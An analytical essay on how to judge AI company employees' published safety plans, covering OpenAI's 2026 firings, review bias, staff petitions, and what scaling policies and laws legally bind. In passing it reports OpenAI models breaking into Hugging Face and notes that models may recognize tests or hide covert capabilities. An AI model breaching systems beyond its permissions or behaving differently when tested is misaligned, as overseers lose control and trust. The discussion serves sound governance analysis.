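OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In the statement covered by CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, the company alleged "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described in their letter, and denied that the decision was about safety concerns or speaking out. It told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that they had violated policies more than once and not only in their dealings with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman added that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't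 the only reason for the firings. The company didn't say what the further breach was, and said in the full statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that it prefers to keep individual employment matters private.

Outsiders can't tell from the public evidence whether OpenAI was punishing outspokenness or investigating a leak, because most of it fits both accounts. All three researchers were outspoken, as one would expect if they were being punished for it. But people who campaign for outside scrutiny also talk to outsiders more than their colleagues do, so a leak investigation would reach them early even if nobody minded their opinions. OpenAI's strong agreement with the letter's recommendations doesn't help much either because, as Mowshowitz points out, the company would have expressed support whether or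 not it meant it. He found that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's record.

That record includes the dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, also over an alleged leak. According to The Free Press Journal's summary of his account, he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. That is uncomfortably close to how people write safety plans, since authors who want good criticism often send drafts to experts elsewhere.

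None of the three employees fired in 2026 reported that OpenAI had cited a public post as the reason, so the dismissals are weak evidence that the company punishes employees for publishing personal plans. They are better evidence that its staff now have a reason to be careful, whichever account is right, because employees who don't know what is allowed will avoid anything that might not be. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues had become afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns.

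In their letter, Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. They also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the program but said it fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

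The terms for one assessor, Apollo Research, amount to a written review policy. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Employees who are not on a pre-approved list can approach the assessors, but Apollo must then involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied to critics that no standards for such programs exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Still, an employee who isn't on the list could not use this channel to tell an assessor privately that a colleague's public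 plan was too optimistic.

### What review does to the evidence

Review and self-censorship can mislead outsiders even if every published sentence is sincere. Suppose a company's staff are evenly split between people who find its prospects reassuring and people who find them alarming, and each group writes 50 drafts. If 90% of the reassuring drafts and 50% of the alarming ones appear, outsiders see 45 reassuring posts and 25 alarming ones. A reader who treats those posts as a poll of the staff will conclude that about 64% find the company's prospects reassuring, when only half do.

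A reader who knew both rates could correct for this by dividing 45 by 0.9 and 25 by 0.5, which gives the original 50 drafts of each kind. But nobody outside the company knows the rates, and probably nobody inside does either, because they depend on fatigue and fear as well as on the communications staff.

Editing can also soften a draft without blocking its publication. If editing makes 10 of the 25 alarming posts in the example sound reassuring, the reassuring share rises to 79% (55 out of 70). The Google DeepMind researcher's preference for technical wording is a mild example of softening. A specialist who reads "self-exfiltration" will understand what the author is worried about, but a journalist may not.

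Delay matters because the subject changes quickly. If alarming drafts take six months longer to clear review than reassuring ones, outsiders will read them alongside reassuring ones written six months later. A delayed plan may also refer to rules that no longer exist. Anthropic revised its scaling policy so often in 2026 that a plan held in review from January to July could have been out of date when it was published.

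Fewer alarming drafts may be published even if employees' opinions stay the same. Suppose the October dismissals made staff more cautious, so that only 20% of alarming drafts now appear instead of 50%. Outsiders would see 45 reassuring posts and 10 alarming ones instead of 25, and the reassuring share would rise from 64% to 82%. A similar shift in OpenAI employees' posts after October 2026 would therefore not be enough to show that the staff have calmed down.

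An employee's silence is very weak evidence of suppressed alarm. Suppose the company has 1,000 employees, half of them reassured and half alarmed, and one in ten on each side writes a draft. With the original filter, 45 reassured employees and 25 alarmed ones publish something, which leaves 455 reassured and 475 alarmed employees who have published nothing. The chance that a silent employee is alarmed is 51%, compared with 50% for an employee picked at random. The likelihood ratio is about 1.04, because 95% of alarmed employees and 91% of reassured ones are silent.

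The ratio is so close to 1 because almost none of the silent employees ever wrote a draft. Silence is stronger evidence when someone who used to write often stops. If Carlsmith published nothing on AI risk for two years, that would be worth noticing, though he said beforehand that he would be busy.

### Review that protects only secrets and accuracy

Defenders of review can fairly answer much of this by saying that review often protects only confidential information and accuracy. Suppose 50 of 100 drafts are reassuring and 50 are alarming. If reviewers stop 20 drafts for revealing secrets, and those drafts are as likely to be reassuring as alarming, outsiders still see an even split, with 40 of each kind. Hatfield-Dodds gave confidentiality and accuracy as his reasons for showing comments to colleagues. The Apollo agreement is an attempt to separate this kind of review from other kinds by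 contract.

Confidentiality can skew the evidence readers see, though. An employee's most alarming evidence may be something they saw an unreleased model do, and removing it can leave a vague worry that readers will dismiss. Secrecy can also remove reassuring evidence. One commenter on *Asks for Anthropic* complained of repeatedly hearing that some company decision "wouldn't seem so bad" to anyone who knew what was happening behind the scenes. The commenter couldn't check this and reasonably gave it little weight.

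Accuracy checks can also be lopsided. A reviewer may ask for a source for the claim that a model is dangerous but not for the claim that it is well understood. Carlini's objection to legal hedging was similar, since each added qualification can be correct while the paper as a whole understates what its authors believe.

Whether employees publish criticism that reveals no secrets helps show which kind of filter a company has. Reviewers who care only about confidentiality have no reason to stop such criticism, so it should appear fairly often. Examples include Carlsmith's published doubts about Anthropic and Korbak's public unhappiness with OpenAI in the months before his dismissal. For OpenAI, the most useful evidence now is what its remaining safety staff have posted since October.

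A reader can also ask the author three questions: who read the draft, whether that person could have stopped publication, and whether the review changed any opinions or only facts. An author can usually answer without revealing anything confidential. Carlsmith answered the first question in one sentence of his post.

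## Judging whether the author's view is shared inside the company

A personal safety plan can pass review unchanged and still describe only its author's view. There is internal consensus on a plan only if most of the relevant staff agree with it, whether or not the company's leaders have adopted it. Outsiders can't poll the staff, so they have to rely on what employees write about each other, what they sign, and how they respond when a colleague speaks out. The evidence from 2026 shows that many employees of the leading companies are worried about what they are building, but it is much weaker on whether they agree about what to do.

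### What employees say about their colleagues

Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI, said in July 2026 that on many topics there is no "OpenAI consensus." An Anthropic researcher wrote on LessWrong that it was frustrating when critics assumed the researcher held the Anthropic "house belief" on a subject, because sometimes the researcher didn't hold it or felt unsure. The researcher suggested that critics attribute such a belief to "many Anthropic staff" instead of the employee they were talking to. Anthropic may have some house beliefs, then, but an outsider can't assume that a given employee holds them.

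Colleagues can disagree widely, as they did in a 2025 LessWrong thread about whether safety researchers at AI companies should publicly call for a ban on building superintelligence. Three commenters seem to have been OpenAI staff, though only one said so outright. The first wrote that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe "seems really bad," and wished the world could coordinate to avoid it. The second opposed a ban or a pause but thought OpenAI should have a culture in which employees feel free to argue for one. The third felt good about speeding up capabilities at OpenAI and put the odds of superintelligence killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades at "tiny." This commenter opposed a pause, partly because computing power would accumulate during it and be available afterward, but would happily support a ban limited to dangerous superintelligence.

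People's jobs were a poor guide to their opinions. An Anthropic employee who works on capabilities was about 70% confident that a global moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement on the status quo. They still thought their own work was probably good on net, because it gave Anthropic more influence. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind was less keen on a ban and thought it had almost no chance politically.

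A few people volunteering their views in one thread can't show how common each view is, but one sincere dissenter is enough to refute a claim of unanimity such as "OpenAI's researchers believe".

### The "Pacing the Frontier" petition

More than a thousand employees jointly warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. It appeared in July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" that research, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

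Metz and Ghaffary reported for Bloomberg, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, that the signers came from nearly a dozen companies. A plain-text copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, listed 1,134 signers on July 28, 267 of them anonymous. By September the total had passed 1,300, according to Fortune (2026).

These totals mean little without the size of each company. Andrew Trask estimated the share of staff who signed by dividing the signatures by the number of staff on LinkedIn, and Mowshowitz reproduces the estimate in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The table also includes Meta's signers, from akrolsmir's slightly earlier count, and what each company or its chief executive said.

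| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share | Public response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | Supported the petition |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | Said the world may one day need to pace AI, and offered to help |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | Google gave a general statement about safety |
| Meta | 62 | Not estimated | Not estimated | Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, opposed the idea |

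The shares are rough estimates, because Trask counted signers by searching the petition's web page for each company's name, and LinkedIn profiles are an unreliable way to count employees. DeepMind's true share is probably lower than 1.9%, because its 199 signers include people from other parts of Google, such as a security chief at Google Cloud, while the headcount seems to cover DeepMind alone.

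Even the exact share of staff who signed would not show how many agreed. If half of the Anthropic staff who agreed with the petition signed it, about 20% of the company agreed. If only one in ten of them signed, nearly everyone did. The same two assumptions give about 7% and 33% for OpenAI. Anthropic's staff may be three times as likely to agree, or they may agree at the same rate and those who agree may have been three times as likely to sign. Signing was also easier at a company whose chief executive had signed. At Meta, Zuckerberg argued against the petitioners' approach on the day they published, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). A signature there may therefore be a stronger sign of conviction.

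The signers also disagreed about what they were signing for. In the comments that akrolsmir collected, Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Grace Atwood, also of Anthropic, wanted the industry to put more of its effort into safety without doing less research. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead, while Michael Thiessen of Google wanted to work with China.

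Some signatories had doubts about pacing automated research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026) highlights Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't be excessive.

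Mowshowitz thinks the petition's wording was masterful because people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks or any immediate action. But the same wording makes the petition a poor test of whether colleagues share an author's personal safety plan. Sam Bowman, Rohin Shah and Joe Carlsmith signed, as did hundreds of their colleagues, and a reader can conclude that these people want the option of slowing down. Signing did not commit any of them to Bowman's views on interpretability or Shah's on how to contain a misaligned model.

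In the 2025 thread, the Google DeepMind researcher said they would be shocked if more than 50 employees across all the companies publicly asked governments to shut down every company, including their own employer. More than 20 times as many people signed the petition, but its request was much milder, so it doesn't refute that guess.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon's case is a better test of agreement because his colleagues were responding to particular claims. He announced on September 8, 2026, that he had resigned from Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* (2026) reproduces most of his thread on X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity by "the end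 of the decade." He added that executives and senior researchers sounded calmer in the press than in private.

Coxon also thought many people at OpenAI hadn't deeply absorbed what was at stake. Anthropic's staff, he said, understood it well but believed they had to build the technology themselves because nobody else would act responsibly.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was "correct here." Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight work, said in a personal capacity that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that many of their staff "desperately want to slow down," according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). Marks and Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, both called Coxon's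 account "broadly accurate," according to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026).

The three employees' support is strong evidence that fear of extinction is a respectable opinion among Anthropic's safety researchers. They worked at Anthropic at the time, wrote under their own names, and had little obvious reason to invent a belief that embarrassed their employer. But three people are about 0.05% of the company, and all three seem to have worked on safety. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, so his account of its culture may deserve less weight than his account of OpenAI's, where he spent most of the three years.

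The colleagues also didn't endorse everything Coxon said. Hubinger agreed that AI could kill everyone but said Anthropic was trying its best, which is hard to reconcile with Coxon's charge of irresponsibility. Their time frames differ too. Coxon's "the end of the decade" was little more than three years away, while Hubinger was talking about ten years. Paddo's summary gives Hubinger's estimate as being for "this decade," which makes the two men's views sound closer than they were.

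Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Paddo compares Coxon's thread with the essay on pacing that Amodei had published the day before, and finds that Coxon and Amodei agree about the danger but not the remedy. Coxon thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. A reader who took "I agree with Jacob" as support for a ban would have misjudged Anthropic's position.

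Hubinger also admitted that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that Anthropic was not clearly on track to solve it. The last stage of Bowman's *Checklist* is about that problem. If Hubinger is right, Anthropic has no plan for that stage, so nobody's account of it can be the company's plan, however many colleagues like it. He added that he thought the risk from present models was low.

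News reports made Hubinger sound more senior than he was. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, calls him "a serving executive." The petition lists him as Anthropic's alignment stress-testing lead, and Hindustan Times found the same role on his LinkedIn page. He was very well placed to know the state of the research, but he wasn't speaking for the company's leadership.

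Paddo and Mowshowitz both describe the replies to Coxon as a preference cascade, in which people reveal a belief they already held once enough others have done so. If they are right, the researchers who voiced support in September already shared his view while they were silent. A cascade can also hide disagreement. An Anthropic employee who thought Coxon was exaggerating had little to gain by saying so to Coxon's tens of millions of readers.

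### Surveys of staff

A well-run anonymous survey of staff about their employer's safety plans would settle much of this, but nobody seems to have published one. AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI company employees, has invited staff of six companies to take an anonymous survey and promised a report. The survey covers whether people know of problems they could raise and what stops them from doing so. It doesn't compare companies, and respondents needn't name their employer, so the report probably won't show whether staff at a particular company share a view.

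A forum post, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (2026), proposes a survey as the first step towards a conditional walkout, in which researchers pledge to stop work if enough others do the same. This is still only a proposal, but the survey question would be more demanding than the petition's because people who say yes could lose their jobs.

In 2022 the research group AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, Fortune reports, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's estimate is close to the 10% figure, so his worry isn't limited to Anthropic. But most researchers in the field don't work at the leading companies, and AI has changed a lot since 2022.

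### Why the people who post are unusual

Without a survey, readers mostly hear from employees who choose to speak, and those employees differ from their colleagues in several ways.

Senior employees' views are more visible. Mowshowitz noticed that support for the petition was far higher among the biggest names than the overall 4%, and thought the organizers had concentrated on them. Well-known researchers also have less to fear from speaking publicly. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, writes that the most sought-after ones have pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and that their employers largely let them say what they like on X. According to Marks, senior employees are generally more concerned about extinction than junior ones. If he is right, posts from senior staff make the workforce look more alarmed than it is.

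The author's team also matters. Safety researchers write most of the personal safety plans, and they presumably chose that career because the risks worried them. The engineers who run the data centers may have quite different views about superintelligence, or none, but they have no professional reason to publish them. Coxon was unusual in coming from pretraining, which is one reason his resignation was informative.

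People with firm opinions are also more likely to post. The petition's website offers slight evidence of this, since only 70 of its 1,134 signers had left a public comment as of July 28. Someone who puts the chance of disaster between 1% and 40% and is unsure whether Anthropic is helping would find a post less satisfying to write than someone who is sure.

Lack of time was the main obstacle for the Anthropic researcher who complained about house beliefs. Posting on a public forum made it worse, since colleagues waiting for the researcher's work could see the researcher commenting there instead. The busiest people may also be closest to the company's decisions.

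The same researcher worried about being misread. Readers try to infer how optimistic Anthropic is from the tone of an employee's comment, and hostile ones look for the most damaging quotation. The researcher's "nightmare" was to write that Anthropic should do something, have people take it as a soft commitment, and leave them feeling misled when it didn't happen. An employee with this fear writes defensively or stays quiet. Personal safety plans are full of sentences about what the company should do, so the fear probably discourages some of the most scrupulous people from writing one.

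Many employees also own shares in their employer, which gives them a financial reason to reassure the public. Skeptics also suspect that talk of apocalypse is a way to advertise how powerful the product is. Coxon answered that suspicion in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He had left before any of his shares vested, which takes six months at Anthropic, so he no longer gained from a higher valuation. That makes his sincerity easier to believe, though it doesn't make his forecast more accurate. An Anthropic employee who does hold equity wrote on LessWrong that it doesn't affect their decisions much and that they would use the money for good. They may be right, but people are bad at judging their own biases.

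Employees who speak publicly are probably more alarmed than the staff as a whole because of their seniority and safety work, though share ownership and fear of bad publicity may make them calmer.

### Safety staff, all staff and leaders

"Anthropic people agree with this" could refer to a few dozen safety researchers, several thousand employees or the handful of people who run the company. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, of whom 200 work on safety. If 80% of the safety staff and 30% of everyone else agree with a plan, 1,600 people agree with it, or 32% of the company. If a quarter of the safety staff post about the plan and only 1% of the others do, about 56% of the posts will support it, and a reader who relies on the posts will wrongly conclude that most of the company agrees.

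Whose views matter most depends on the plan. If Bowman proposes that Anthropic test its models for hidden goals, the safety researchers' views matter most, because they would do the work and could probably start without persuading the sales staff. A plan to delay a profitable model needs the leaders' support. The wider staff's views matter when the company can't easily replace the people who object.

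Leaders can also disagree with each other. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes this as part of an "existential debate" inside the company. His essay shows what one very influential person thinks, but if the company is still debating the matter, it isn't yet evidence of a settled view among its leaders.

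An outsider can check whether colleagues have commented on a plan, as Hubinger did on Coxon's thread, and note which sentence they endorsed. Agreement from another team is stronger evidence than agreement from the author's own, because teammates tend to have read the same papers and had the same arguments. Criticism is also useful because it shows that at least one colleague felt free to disagree. If nobody has responded, the reader has only the author's own estimate, such as Bowman's remark that most of his colleagues would dispute some major points.

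### When a dissenter is the better guide

One could object that consensus is the wrong thing to look for, because companies don't decide by majority vote. A forecaster may learn more from one person involved in a decision than from a thousand who aren't. Holden Karnofsky led the rewriting of Anthropic's scaling policy, and in the months before, his opinion would have been more useful to a forecaster than a poll of the staff, even if most of them had disagreed with him.

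Curi's reporting supports the objection. Curi describes a small group of elite researchers who have repeatedly clashed with company strategy and sometimes changed it, and argues that any deal the companies strike will have to satisfy their top scientists. These researchers dissent from current policy, but their views may later become company policy.

A dissenter with no influence can also forecast well by understanding how the leaders think. Four days before Amodei published his essay on pacing, Coxon wrote that Anthropic's people would keep building because they trusted nobody else to do it responsibly. Paddo treats this as a prediction that came true. It was fairly easy to make, since Anthropic had reasoned that way for years, but it was more accurate than anything a reader could have inferred from the number of employees who wanted to slow down.

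It is hard to pick the right dissenter in advance. Outsiders remember the dissenters who prevailed and forget those who lost the argument, and some of the most outspoken lose their access, as OpenAI's October dismissals showed. Seniority isn't a reliable guide either. When Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI lab, signed the petition, his chief executive came out against it the same day.

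## Reading what the official policy binds the company to do

A company's official scaling policy records what its leaders have formally agreed to, even if its employees disagree. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all mix firm commitments with goals and recommendations in their policies, and each company can rewrite its own. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy "our voluntary framework." To hold a company to its policy, a reader has to find the sentences that commit it to something and then check whether any law makes them binding.

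### What Anthropic requires of itself

The current RSP, version 3.4, has a table with one column for what Anthropic plans to do at each capability threshold and another for what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the industry-wide column unilaterally.

Anthropic's plans for itself can differ greatly from its recommendations for the industry. It recommends that, once AI can dramatically speed up AI research, developers protect their models even from attackers backed by top-tier states. It expects this to require roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by the think tank RAND. Its own plan for that stage includes finishing some ambitious security research projects and keeping logs of all critical AI development work, which it could do without reaching the fourth level. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic turned this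 standard into a recommendation in February 2026, when it also dropped its pause commitment, but that it didn't lower any protections already in place. Mowshowitz accepts that a company's plans can differ from what it wants for the whole industry, but he thinks Anthropic should try very hard to do at least what it says everyone should have to do.

Other parts of the policy are firmer. Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections at least as strong as they are now, and not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage employees from raising safety concerns in public. Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company says it will protect them from retaliation. The promises to employees make it somewhat less risky for them to publish a critical personal safety plan.

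### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic has promised to delay development or release in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It would then delay until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make such an argument. It would then delay until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs.

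Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is probably when outsiders would most want one. Anthropic also admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either situation exists. In other cases it "would strongly consider pausing," which leaves the choice to the company. If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

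Anthropic can do more than the RSP requires. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that in November 2026 the company put off training its next model until January to meet higher safety and security standards. Amodei describes Anthropic's recent voluntary measures as first steps that he hopes "to formalize over time." Until that happens, Anthropic could reverse most of them without breaching the RSP.

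### How easily Anthropic can change the policy

Anthropic's board approves changes to the RSP, so it matters who controls the board. Mowshowitz describes the arrangement in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, his reading of the registration statement the company filed before selling shares to the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors who will make up a majority of the board. But the founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and together with employees they can overrule the Trust. The board must consult the Trust about changes to the RSP but doesn't need its approval. An outsider therefore can't count on the Trust to block a weaker version.

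A company can amend its policy to remove a promise before it falls due. In 2023, Anthropic committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the ASL-4 definition was missing. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4, but Obsolete found that the policy lacked the detailed warning-sign tests Anthropic had originally promised.

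The RSP's changelog supports part of Anthropic's answer. In the entry for March 31, 2025, Anthropic announced that it had decided not to keep its commitment to define the next level's tests in advance. So it broke no rule in force when it released the model, but it still let down anyone who had relied on the 2023 text. Anyone quoting the RSP should give the version and date.

According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic said in its registration statement that it was considering another update to the RSP that would preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

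### The Roadmap, Risk Reports and external review

Version 3.0 of the RSP introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, one of three new ways for outsiders to follow what Anthropic is doing. The roadmap lists goals that Anthropic doesn't treat as hard commitments, though Anthropic says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it can't meet it. All full-time employees can read the unredacted roadmap, so an employee who writes a personal safety plan may know of goals that the public doesn't.

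Some Roadmap goals are specific enough to check. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks (ways to get around a model's safeguards) at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty program combined. It had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by January 1, 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed the goal on October 6, 2026, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run between April and September. That is a good record for a nonbinding goal, though Anthropic made the comparison itself.

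Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report on all its public models and some that it uses only internally. In it, the company must explain whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks. The misalignment part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is structured much like a safety case, with eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The company then lists reasons it could be wrong, such as that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment.

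Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report. If the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models would pose the risk anyway, the board and the Trust must approve it too. If Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must keep to the description or disclose noteworthy departures. An employee's personal plan creates no such duty, though the company's duty is mainly to be open about changes.

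Anthropic must arrange an outside review when a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the report's conclusions. The Trust approves the reviewers and can also ask for a review at other times. Reviewing organizations must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their findings.

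METR reviewed the August report's section on automated research and publicly disagreed about whether the models had crossed the early-warning threshold, so the process can produce unwelcome conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's text. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted information.

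The RSP requires a review when a model crosses the automated-research threshold. It isn't clear whether Anthropic's declaration of November 10 triggers this rule. The declaration was based on future models, so Anthropic could perhaps argue that no model has crossed the threshold yet. Zinner notes that the company found that its newest model had not crossed it but called that finding "uncertain."

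About once a year, Anthropic must also hire an outside party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This review doesn't cover results, so a company could make a terrible decision and still pass if the required people had signed the required report.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has been rewriting its Preparedness Framework since August 2026, but the April 2025 version still seems to be the latest it has published. Under that version, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision on safeguards and releases, and a committee of the board can reverse it. Amendments go through a similar process, in which the Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and then the leadership decides.

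OpenAI's policy also lets it relax its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are stricter than an unconditional right to match competitors, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met most of them.

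The April 2025 rewrite also shows how a company can remove a subject from its policy. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) highlighted that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the same rewrite as bringing "stronger requirements" for reducing risks sufficiently. AI Lab Watch objected that OpenAI mostly didn't specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, and concluded that the framework wasn't much of a commitment. This seems at least partly right to me, since a company can always claim to have met a standard that doesn't state how sure it must be.

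Google's framework is probably the loosest of the three. In the September 2025 version, Google described its security levels as recommendations and warned that one company's precautions would do much less good if others didn't adopt them. Internal councils reviewed the company's response when a model reached an alert threshold. Google gave no outside body the power to check its compliance and set out no amendment procedure as formal as Anthropic's.

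### The laws behind published policies

Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have turned parts of this voluntary system into legal duties.

| Law | What the company must publish | Must it follow its framework? | Maximum penalty | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a transparency report with each new frontier model | Yes | $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
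| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as in California | Yes | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Duties start January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose AI rules | A summary of training data; the safety framework goes to regulators, with a public summary only where necessary | Companies must manage serious risks, and those that signed the EU's code of practice also undertake to follow their frameworks | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2, 2025; fines since August 2, 2026 |

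California and New York also forbid large developers to make materially false or misleading claims about how they follow their frameworks, and the EU can fine a company for giving regulators misleading information. California makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It also requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days and to follow rules protecting whistleblowers. Both duties were already in the bill when The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* described it in September 2025.

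The duty to comply covers the framework a company publishes to satisfy the law, which may not be its scaling policy. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for California and the EU, and says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance document, so it could break a promise in the RSP without violating SB 53, unless it made the same promise in that document. The compliance document is therefore the first place to look for a legal obligation.

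California's ban on false statements is broader than the duty to comply because it also covers what a developer says elsewhere about catastrophic risks from its models and how it manages them. Anthropic could violate the ban by falsely claiming in the RSP to have a safeguard in place, but probably not by describing a plan it sincerely held and later changed.

A company can also weaken its framework legally. Under SB 53, it must publish any material change within 30 days, explain its reasons, and then follow the new version. The law therefore helps outsiders hold the company to its current framework, but not to an earlier version.

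Only California's attorney general can sue under SB 53, and the fines are small for companies of this size. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The European penalty is more serious, since 3% of the $35 billion that Anthropic earned in the year to September 2026 would be just over $1 billion.

Congress could replace the state duties. On October 16, 2026, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft federal bill, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The bill would override state rules on public risk disclosures, third-party audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Developers would instead have to establish safety frameworks under federal law. The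 federal government could block a model only with a judge's approval, and only if there was an imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

In June, Anthropic had written in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that any override of state law should be "surgical." The draft bill came out of the Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic (2026) published the same month. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft as discussion language that didn't include everything Anthropic wanted, and said the company would revise the section on state law. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that the draft was nowhere near the "very strong federal standard" that Anthropic had said should be a condition of overriding the states. The dispute doesn't affect anyone's duties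 unless Congress passes such a bill.

### Why an employee's post rarely binds the company

None of these laws turns an employee's personal safety plan into a company framework. The plan could still bind the company if the employee had authority to make promises on its behalf. American courts recognize two main kinds of such authority.

An employee has actual authority if the company has given them good reason to believe it wants them to act on its behalf, for example by telling them so or by giving them a job that normally involves making decisions for it. An employee has apparent authority if something the company did leads outsiders to reasonably believe that the employee can act for it. An employee can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have it.

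In the *Checklist*, Sam Bowman writes that for ASL-4 models "we'll commit to putting together a safety case." Anthropic's permission to publish this did not by itself authorize him to make promises for the company, and leading a research group doesn't normally carry that authority either. His preface also disclaims any firm commitment on Anthropic's behalf, so a reader could hardly claim to have believed he was making one. The case for apparent authority would be stronger if Anthropic had put the same sentence on its own site without a disclaimer and promoted it as the company's plan.

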